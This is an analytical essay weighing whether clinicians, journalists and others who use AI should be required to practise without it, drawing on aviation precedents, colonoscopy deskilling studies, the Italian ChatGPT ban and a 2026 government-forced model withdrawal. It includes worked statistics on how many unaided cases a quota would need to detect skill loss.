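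EASA and EUROCONTROL have made firmer plans for the equipment than for training. They scheduled work in 2026 on arranging VOR and DME stations to provide the best coverage, and by 2028 they want simulators that can reproduce interference. But their short-term plan gives no date or responsible organisation for assessing whether to make crew training mandatory. They list the training requirement among the measures for after 2030, so Europe may improve its backup network years before it requires crews to train to use it.

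## Proposals for minimum unaided practice with AI

Some doctors want clinicians who use AI to keep practising without it, and they cite pilots as the model. Much of their concern comes from a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In that study, experienced doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after they had begun using it for some patients than they had before. Two larger studies have since found no such loss. None of the proposals specifies how much unaided practice a clinician needs.

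### What doctors want to borrow from aviation

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposals. Three of its ten authors work in Lufthansa's flight safety department and the other seven in ophthalmology. They argue that hospitals can't tell whether clinicians are losing skills unless they measure how those clinicians perform without AI. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly tests the people who grade its images, but most specialists take no such test after their final exams.

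The table sets their main proposals beside the closest precedents from aviation and the US Navy.

| Proposal | Closest precedent | Status of the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Regular measurement of performance without AI | Proficiency checks for pilots | Required, though pilots may use automation for parts of them |
| A minimum number of cases without AI | A quota for hand flying on ordinary flights | The FAA advises airlines against quotas that lack scientific support |
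| Simulations in which the AI fails | Simulator training with false airspeed readings | Required every 24 months for US airline pilots |
| Unannounced breaks from AI | Unexpected scenarios in simulator training | The FAA suggests them |
| No AI until a trainee has basic competence | Teaching navigators to work without electronics first | The Navy chose this order for one course |

Ong and colleagues call the second proposal "manual proficiency quotas". They would also use the results of these AI-free cases as a baseline, so that a hospital could tell if either the clinician or the AI got worse. They take the idea of unannounced breaks from a 2024 paper by Hunter and colleagues on "reliance drills".

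They also suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of relying on it too much. Agreement alone would be hard to interpret, because a clinician who checks every case carefully will also agree with an AI that is usually right. A hospital would learn more from cases where the AI was wrong.

Ong and colleagues are right on the main point about aviation, that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when conditions suit. A required minimum number of unaided cases would therefore be stricter than the practice that inspired it. They are less careful in calling the loss of flying skill "predictable and reversible", since nobody has measured how quickly airline pilots lose it. They also cite a European requirement for 48 hours of simulator training every three years, but pilots spend part of that time using automation, so it doesn't set a minimum for unaided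 practice.

Verdonk (2026) repeats the precedent in *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters*, a letter to JMIR Medical Education. He proposes exercises in which trainees lose access to AI, along with "defined thresholds of unaided proficiency", but does not suggest a level for the thresholds. Verdonk works at a French military research institute and is concerned about doctors in war zones, disasters and remote places, where AI may be unavailable just when they are under most stress.

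Verdonk calls minimum unaided practice "standard" in aviation and cites Ong and colleagues, who don't say that. US rules require airline pilots to fly some manoeuvres by hand in the simulator, but the FAA only encourages hand flying on ordinary flights. A hospital would be mistaken to adopt a quota on the belief that airlines had proved its value. The Navy's daily celestial navigation is a closer precedent for a quota, though many ships seem to have neglected it.

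### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI in the Polish study marked suspected growths on the screen as the doctor worked.

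Four Polish centres installed this AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

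| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably mostly less dangerous.

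The fall was also uneven between women and men. The five women among the 19 endoscopists saw their combined rate drop from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The women did only about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since doctors who do unusually well over three months have often been lucky as well as skilled, and their later results tend to be more ordinary. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

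#### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks into the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to the UK's Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could also have left doctors tired or short of time (reprinted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

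The researchers had no record of how long the doctors took, and a rushed doctor may withdraw the camera too quickly and miss growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. She also notes that the doctors' detection rates were below the US target of 35 percent, so the result may not apply to American endoscopists.

The detection rate with AI is a further reason for doubt. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If the Polish doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. Yet they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with AI, down from 28.4 percent before they had it. A change that affected all patients, such as a different mix of cases or less time for each, would explain a drop both with and without AI. This evidence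 isn't decisive, because the drop from 28.4 to 25.3 percent could be due to chance, and doctors who had become less attentive might also miss more with AI.

Budzyń and Romańczyk at first told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a December 2025 reply to letters, they and a colleague called the study hypothesis-generating and wrote that the field needed trials to test whether the effect was real.

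#### A lost skill or a changed habit

Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. Doctors used to waiting for the AI's markers could keep waiting when there are none. If so, they may need to restore a careful search pattern, which could take much less time than relearning how to recognise an adenoma.

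In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret it more favourably. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

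In another letter printed with theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, recommend periodic AI-free sessions for trainees and structured tests of competence. They also want training to cover serrated lesions, a type of growth that the Polish study left out of its detection rate. They are more concerned that doctors using AI may wait for its markers instead of searching systematically, and so miss lesions that the AI also misses.

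However, the Polish doctors were already getting regular unaided practice. They did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (47 percent) without AI, an average of about 11 per doctor per month, although some did far fewer. If the fall was a real loss of skill, this much practice did not prevent it, and a quota of ten a month probably wouldn't either. If other changes at the centres caused the fall, the study gives little reason to set a quota. The study therefore supports measuring unaided performance more strongly than it supports requiring a fixed amount of practice.

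### Attempts to find the same loss elsewhere

The closest test so far is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they had access to AI. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

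| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |

The experienced doctors' rate was 1.1 points lower after AI than before it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures are consistent with a real fall of up to about five points, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

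The two studies also tested slightly different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only while people are using it, and that the effect then fades, which would fit a changed habit better than a lost skill. Another possible reason for the different results is that the AI had no detectable effect on the experienced Norwegians even when it was on. They may have paid it little attention, which would have made them unlikely to become dependent on it.

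A third study resembles the Polish one more closely on this point. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it, in matched patients, between 2021 and 2023. Detection without AI did not decline, although the centre used AI in its other rooms throughout. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which might hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

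*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnoses up to August 2026. Its only evidence that doctors lose unaided skill after routinely using AI is the Polish study, which it classes as a signal that needs testing. Sánchez chose the studies by judgment and screened them alone, so he may have missed some. But there is little direct evidence for this widespread worry, and the larger studies suggest the opposite.

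A stronger trial would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for several months, test both groups without it, and then swap them. Budzyń and colleagues call for trials of this kind. Researchers could also retest everyone some weeks after removing the AI to see whether any loss of skill lasts.

### Doctors who learn with AI

Never-skilling needs a different test, because trainees have no earlier level of skill to lose. Researchers would have to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided.

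Trials so far mostly measure how trainees perform while the AI is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped these doctors find more adenomas, but the review concludes that research should prioritise AI's effect on their later unaided performance.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six endoscopists into independent practice. Those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. This is encouraging, but six doctors are too few to separate the effect of training from differences in talent. The result would be evidence against never-skilling, where trainees who rely on AI never acquire the unaided skill,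 only if the later colonoscopies were done without AI.

The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate after it was removed was about the same as at the start of the study. They neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI. However, each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they weren't beginners. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed, which makes the result for this group less certain.

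These findings lead to conflicting advice. Pedersen and colleagues want hospitals to give AI to trainees and early-career doctors first, because those doctors gain most from it. Ong and colleagues want to restrict trainees' access until they have basic competence, and cite evidence that people who learn with AI tools acquire shallower knowledge. Both could be right if trainees did their first 100 or so colonoscopies unaided before receiving AI. Nobody has tested whether that is the right point to introduce it. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees needed more than 300 colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate.

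Delaying trainees' access to AI would put some patients at risk, since trainees working without it would probably miss some growths that it would have marked. A supervising doctor could reduce that risk by watching the AI's output on a separate screen and intervening after the trainee has finished examining each section of the bowel.

### What ten unaided cases a month can show

Suppose a hospital requires each endoscopist to do ten colonoscopies a month without AI and uses the results to find out who has lost skill. One doctor's true detection rate then falls from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the same as the Polish average. The hospital wants an 80 percent chance of noticing, and it accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when nothing has changed. The number of unaided cases it needs in each period is approximately:

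*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate, 0.284, and *p*₂ is the new rate, 0.224. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in a test that looks for changes in either direction. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

1. The first term is 2.8² = 7.84.
2. The second is 0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776 = 0.377.
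3. The difference between the rates is 0.06, and its square is 0.0036.
4. The hospital therefore needs 7.84 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 cases, in each period.

The hospital needs 820 cases from before the decline and another 820 from after it. At ten cases a month, each set would take almost seven years to collect. If the hospital instead compared three months before with three months after, it would have 30 cases in each period. It should expect the doctor to find adenomas in eight or nine patients in the first period and about seven in the second. A gap that small often occurs by chance, so the hospital would detect the real decline less than one time in ten.

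One of the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 36.1 percent of 216 colonoscopies before AI and 28.5 percent of 260 afterwards. A fall of more than seven points would worry a head of department, but it could still be chance. Another doctor's rate almost doubled from 14.3 percent, based on even fewer colonoscopies.

A hospital that already knew the doctor's earlier rate precisely from years of records would need only about 420 new cases, which would take three and a half years at ten a month. A larger loss would take fewer cases to detect. If the doctor's rate halved, about 130 cases in each period would be enough, which is still more than a year of quota cases.

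Pooling cases across doctors is faster. Nineteen endoscopists each doing ten unaided cases a month would reach 820 in a little over four months, though the hospital would need somewhat more cases because doctors differ from one another. The hospital could then tell whether the department as a whole had declined, but not which doctors needed help. The quota that Ong and colleagues propose could therefore provide a baseline for a busy department, but rarely for one endoscopist. The quota would work better for people who read dozens of images a day.

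A hospital would assess an individual doctor better by using a test with known answers. It could show every endoscopist the same recorded examinations, many with growths that are easy to miss, and count how many growths each doctor spotted. This would measure how well doctors recognise growths but not how well they handle the camera. The hospital would also have to keep changing the recordings, or doctors would learn the test, as pilots have done with the engine-out approach.

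Unaided cases also carry a risk for patients. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the trials that Zhou cites, then doctors would find adenomas in almost one fewer patient for every ten colonoscopies they do without it. The difference may be much smaller in ordinary practice. Zhou's own hospital tried AI for three months, found no significant improvement and stopped using it. But a hospital that believes its AI helps patients needs a good reason to switch it off for some of them, and requiring ten unaided cases a month is hard to defend without evidence that ten is enough. Unaided practice on recorded cases or simulators avoids this risk.

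### Who requires it

In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses said they might lose skills by relying too much on AI. Hospitals have begun adding safeguards, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes one at Banner Health, a US hospital system that scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Vetting AI tools may help prevent never-skilling, in which trainees never acquire a skill, but it doesn't require anyone to work without the tools.

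Neither Ong and colleagues nor Verdonk names a hospital, professional body or regulator that requires a minimum amount of work without AI. Such requirements may exist, since hospitals don't always publish their internal rules. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in 2019 and has since published a curriculum on using AI safely. Levartovsky and Kopylov caution that little evidence supports guidelines on training with AI.

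Any body that wanted to require unaided practice would first have to decide which skills to protect. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, told Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he said, they can handle many of those complications without open surgery. A rule requiring every surgeon to keep practising open operations might have become less useful over that time. This is one surgeon's recollection, and the change he described depended on the newer techniques becoming good enough to deal with their own complications.

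### De-skilling and EASA's AI proposal

When the European aviation regulator EASA (2025) asked aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI, they expressed concern that human knowledge and abilities could degrade if AI took over tasks. On 10 November 2025, the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and is meant to apply across aviation.

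Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that EASA's proposal would require organisations to assess risks before asking for permission to use AI. But EASA's summary of the proposal doesn't mention de-skilling or give a figure for the unaided ability that people must keep.

The proposal is the first of two. EASA told Halldale that the second will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. Those rules already cover pilots' training and checks, so the second proposal would be a natural place for any requirement to practise without AI.

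In 2026 the agency also released a draft of the third issue of its guidance on AI, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes three levels: AI assists people at Level 1, cooperates with them at Level 2, and may operate with the human user at a distance or absent at Level 3. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where people would have the fewest chances to practise. But the head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035.

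The AI in the Polish study would probably count as Level 1, since it only pointed out suspected growths and left the decision to the doctor. If that study did find a real loss of skill, regulators can't assume that people will keep their skills just because they still make every decision.

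## Does the aviation precedent carry over to AI?

The case for requiring people to practise without AI rests on four premises:

1. People lose skills they don't use.
2. The loss matters, because an AI system can fail or its owner can withdraw it.
3. Required practice preserves the skill at an acceptable cost.
4. AI resembles cockpit automation closely enough for the same reasoning to apply.

A regulator who wants a reliance threshold needs all four. Someone could agree that skills fade and still oppose a threshold, because another AI model can take over or because patients would suffer while their doctors practised without AI. Events in 2026 have strengthened both sides of the argument. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, which made a sudden loss of AI easier to imagine. But AI also became much better than unaided people at some tasks, so practising unaided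 on real cases now means a greater loss in quality.

### Whether AI users lose skills or gain them

Pilots' cognitive skills seem to fade without practice, but studies of doctors who use AI conflict. An opponent of thresholds can also argue that AI helps people learn. The best evidence comes from Italy, which banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by software developers in Italy with activity by those in France and Portugal. It covered 88,022 developers, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian developers' output of code fell by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent.

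The researchers counted the languages developers took up and didn't test whether they could write code in them alone. A fall in that count without ChatGPT suggests that it was helping developers to learn, but they may have published code they couldn't have written themselves. In the South Korean study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users to go without AI language models for four working days. One of them, an undergraduate, said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. On GitHub she might look like someone acquiring a skill, but she is probably a case of never-skilling.

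All ten participants said using language models had held back their skills. The researchers didn't test this. They interpret the disruption mostly as a sign that people had reorganised their work around AI, which is different from losing an ability.

The fall in Italian developers' output has the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer finished 100 tasks a month before ChatGPT existed and 110 with it. A drop to 100 during a ban would mean she had lost only the help, while a drop to 90 would mean she had also lost some of her own ability. Bonabi and colleagues compared the ban with weeks when developers already had ChatGPT, so their figures can't distinguish lost help from lost ability.

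### The withdrawal of June 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown soon after midnight, so users had at most a few hours' warning.

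The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored both models to their previous users.

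Aviation regulators also withdraw technology, as they did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Airlines parked the aircraft, so nobody had to fly them by hand. But when an AI model becomes unavailable, the work it was doing usually still has to be done.

#### How users coped

Most users probably coped easily with the suspensions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they had barely started using the models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), and Anthropic's other models kept working. Forrester's *Total Recall* reached a similar conclusion, since few businesses had built anything important on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but having access to a model doesn't mean depending on it, and three days is too short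 a time to lose a professional skill.

Cybersecurity companies complained most. Some had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. More than 100 executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws as the technique that had apparently alarmed the government. Both statements could be true. The flaws Anthropic examined were few and simple, so rival models might match Fable on those but not on harder ones. The executives and Anthropic both wanted the ban to end, and neither measured how much security work went undone.

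The withdrawal shows that a widely available model can disappear in an evening, but it is little evidence of what happens to people who have relied on one for years. Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked a live AI model of this kind, although Italy had already imposed a longer ban on a product people had been using for months.

Even in Italy, the first few days of the ChatGPT ban seem to have done little harm. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, described by Bonabi and colleagues, compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. It found no significant overall change in developers' output, and less experienced developers even did better without ChatGPT. Over the longer period that Bonabi and colleagues studied, output fell, and beginners' productivity was affected most. The two teams measured output differently, so the length of the ban may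 not be the only reason their results differ.

People can also cope with a short loss of AI by postponing work. The South Korean participants put off tasks, abandoned some and settled for less polished writing. They found ordinary web searches laborious and often underestimated how long work would take without AI. They knew they would have AI back after four days, which made postponing easier. A newsroom on election night or a hospital with a patient in pain can't wait that long.

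### Whether another model is enough

A person who loses access to one model can usually switch to another, which costs less than keeping people in practice and may produce better work. This is a serious objection to requiring unaided skill, and it is largely right for a withdrawal like the one in June. Forrester advises companies to test substitutes beforehand, because models behave differently, and warns that a foreign model brings its own political risks. Gartner advises companies to decide in advance which tasks can move to another model and to pause any task for which lower quality would be unacceptable.

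Switching to a rival AI service works only if the rival is still running. If two services each failed on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons, both would fail together on only one day in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as the failure of an internet company, also took both down on one day in 1,000, the chance of losing both would rise to about 11 days in 10,000, and the shared cause would account for ten of those 11. Adding a third service would hardly help unless it was unaffected by the shared cause.

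One event can disrupt several services at once. Oh and colleagues note that an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world in November 2025. A government could also issue one order to several AI companies. If millions of people moved to the remaining service at once, it might not have enough capacity. Forrester suggests that companies explore running models on their own computers. This would protect a hospital from a broken internet connection or an order to a distant supplier, but not from a power cut or an attack on its own network.

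Gartner expects that where a company bought a model for its exceptional ability, the work may "fail back" to people. But if a slightly weaker model can't do a task, an employee often can't either. People are a better fallback for tasks that they still do adequately but slowly.

A second model also gives limited protection against an answer that is wrong but looks right. It can catch some errors, but two models trained on much of the same text may make the same one, just as two electronic charts show the same false position when the GPS receiver they share is wrong. In that case, someone has to know enough about the subject to question both answers.

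#### Preparing for a deliberate attack

Herb Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, argued for unaided practice when the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation. In *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* (Lin, 2015), he recalled a 1997 military exercise that had exposed serious weaknesses in US computer systems. A Navy captain told him afterwards that he would drill his cruiser's crew without their electronics when he returned to command. Lin wanted the armed forces to do this on a much larger scale, including teaching soldiers to navigate with paper maps and compasses.

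Lin's argument applies to AI because an attacker can disable several systems together and choose the worst moment to do it, so the record of ordinary breakdowns may understate the risk. The argument also suggests a need for whole-crew drills, which individual practice quotas would not replace. A company that switched off all its AI models for a day would learn which work stopped, including work that nobody had realised depended on them.

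Lin did not estimate what the drills would cost or how often crews needed them. He thought people should also learn to use electronic systems well, so his argument supports spending some time on manual procedures but doesn't show how much is enough.

### When practice costs too much

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that gives strong evidence that practicing medicine without AI can lead to more wrong diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system was right in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 percent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

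According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of medical experts who decide what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in an examination. It then orders tests, revises its possible diagnoses based on the results, and orders more tests if needed. So Microsoft's test covered more of a doctor's work than diagnosing a disease from a complete file.

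But these were simulations, and the researchers did not measure whether patients would have recovered. The doctors also worked alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases, and that none took part. The gap would probably be smaller at a hospital with good specialists. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments of real patients with doctors' independent ones.

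#### Weighing practice against lost diagnoses

Suppose the gap were real and a hospital made its doctors handle 100 of these hard cases a year without AI. They would make 36 correct diagnoses instead of 83, a loss of 47. Suppose also that this practice kept their unaided accuracy at 36 percent, when it would otherwise have fallen to 30 percent (a figure invented for this example). During an AI outage, the doctors would then make six more correct diagnoses per 100 hard cases than they would have without the practice. The AI would have to be unavailable for about 780 hard cases a year for the gain to match the loss.

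The calculation would be quite different for a task that people and AI perform almost equally well, or one where a mistake during an outage does far more harm than a mistake during practice. Pilots are closer to this situation, since they can fly an approach by hand in good weather with little added risk.

A hospital could also have doctors write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The doctors would practice working unaided, and patients would still benefit from both diagnoses. A navigator does much the same by working out a sextant position before looking at GPS. Pilots can't do this with a landing, because the aircraft can't follow both the pilot's path and the autopilot's. The method takes time and would work poorly in an emergency, and a doctor who knows the AI's answer is coming may think less hard.

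If the doctor's and the AI's errors were independent, both would be correct in about 30 percent of the hard cases and exactly one would be correct in about 59 percent. When only one was correct, it would be the AI nine times out of ten, so a generalist who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would do harm. Unaided skill at this level is a weak check on the AI, though doctors may still notice particular mistakes, such as a missed allergy, much more reliably than they can solve the whole case.

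#### Giving up a skill

Doctors already depend on aids that nobody asks them to practise without. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in Microsoft's study, doctors' accuracy on the hard cases fell from 36 to 22 percent when they couldn't use textbooks or online references. Requiring them to memorise more would be a strange response, since a hospital can keep spare books.

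An organisation can reasonably let its staff lose a skill if it has another fallback that won't fail for the same reason as the AI, or if the work can wait until the AI is working again. It should also check that people don't need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes or to learn something else they will need. A trainee who never takes a patient's history may struggle to judge which questions an AI has left out. If the skill might become useful again, a few people should stay good enough at it to teach it.

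If a hospital lost its preferred model for Microsoft's system, it could fall back on another, probably with some loss of accuracy. Microsoft tested the system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IT之家 reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models. To decide whether its doctors also needed to practise, the hospital would want to compare them with the weakest version of the system it would accept.

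### How far AI resembles a cockpit

Aviation authorities can enforce minimum standards for unaided skill because they know who is flying, what the automation is supposed to do, and where to test people safely. Some of this is true of AI in hospitals, but very little is true of general chatbots.

| | Airliner automation | AI in hospitals | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed users | Yes, with regular checks | Yes, but seldom tested without AI | No |
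| Regulator | One national authority covers aircraft, pilots and airlines | Responsibility is often divided | No single authority |
| Simulators | Required for airline pilots | Good in some specialties, often used irregularly | None for most uses |
| Task | Hold a path, height or speed | Sometimes narrow, such as marking growths | Almost any question |
| Operating limits | Certified | Stated for some products | Few precise limits |

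The last row matters because a pilot can know before a flight when an automatic system is unsuitable. For example, automatic landing systems have a certified maximum crosswind, above which pilots may not use them. Ong and colleagues contrast this with language models, which can give a confident but wrong answer with no sign that they have reached their limits. The contrast is only partial, because cockpit automation can also mislead its users, as the autothrottle did on Asiana 214.

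Arthur Lazarus, a physician, rejects the comparison with autopilots more firmly in *AI in medicine vs. aviation* (2026). He is responding to a doctor who had been on an aircraft that landed itself in near-zero visibility and hoped AI would one day handle the trickiest diagnoses in the same way. Lazarus replies that the landing system has a fixed runway, predictable physics and explicit rules, whereas in medicine people may disagree about what a good outcome would be. He also argues that responsibility is clear when an aircraft lands itself, but that nobody knows who should answer for an AI that misses a cancer.

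Lazarus's point about responsibility overstates how clear responsibility is in aviation, since two French courts disagreed about whether the companies were to blame for Air France 447. His other points are stronger, but they are better arguments against handing decisions to AI than against keeping people in practice. If an AI may face situations its designers never tested, its users need more skill of their own. Lazarus prefers the image of a pilot who knows when to question the instruments, and a pilot can do that only by keeping the skill to fly without trusting them.

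People use AI for such a wide range of tasks that their unaided skill is harder to test than a pilot's. An examiner can ask a pilot to fly an approach without the flight director and measure how far the aircraft strays from its path. Nobody can write a comparable test for everything that people ask a chatbot. AI may therefore create a greater need for unaided skill than cockpit automation does, even though regulators have fewer ways to require it.

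Ong and colleagues accept that medicine differs from aviation, for example in having weaker central governance, and want to borrow some principles from aviation without copying all its rules. One principle is that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step until they do. Chatbots have no official levels of automation, but a user can do something similar by first asking only for sources and reading them, and then searching without the chatbot.

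### A surgeon, a newsroom and a citizen

#### The surgeon

A surgeon might remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery with an AI that labels the anatomy on her screen. The labels help her avoid cutting the nearby bile duct. She is competent unaided if she can recognise the duct herself when the labels vanish or mark the wrong structure, and can then finish the operation or stop it safely.

Her hospital or professional board could test this by showing her recorded operations without labels, then having her operate in a simulator where the labels fail partway through. The simulator exercise would show whether she notices the failure, which a test with the AI off from the start would not.

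A poor test result could reasonably lead the hospital to restrict the surgeon, because her patient is unconscious and can't judge the danger. The hospital could first give her more practice, and then let her operate only with a colleague present who can work without the labels. It should be slow to stop her altogether, because if she is very safe with the AI and her replacement is less safe, stopping her could injure more patients than the rare failure would. Like charter captains who fly with an autopilot instead of a second pilot, she should be tested both with the aid and without it.

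#### The newsroom

A newsroom that checks facts with a chatbot needs a different kind of unaided skill. Its staff should be able to trace a claim to the document or person it came from and judge whether that source is reliable, both before the deadline. Not every reporter has to be good at this, as long as enough people on each shift are.

Even defining "unaided" takes some care. Oh and colleagues offered participants who struggled to avoid AI two browser extensions, one called "Bye Bye, Google AI", because an ordinary search could expose them to AI again. If a newsroom banned only chatbots during an exercise, its staff might still use AI-written summaries in their search results.

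An editor could plant 50 errors in a set of practice articles and have staff check them without AI. If they caught 40, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent, so a test of this size could reveal a collapse in skill but not a small decline. The editor should also count how often staff rejected true statements, since someone who doubted everything would catch every error. In a further round, the editor could give staff wrong answers from a chatbot to see whether they believed them.

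The South Korean participants' habits would be risky in a newsroom. One said she preferred switching chatbots to asking people when she wanted another perspective. A reporter who did the same might never call the witness who could settle a question. Participants also accepted lower standards when AI was unavailable. Tired journalists who did so might publish a doubtful claim instead of holding it.

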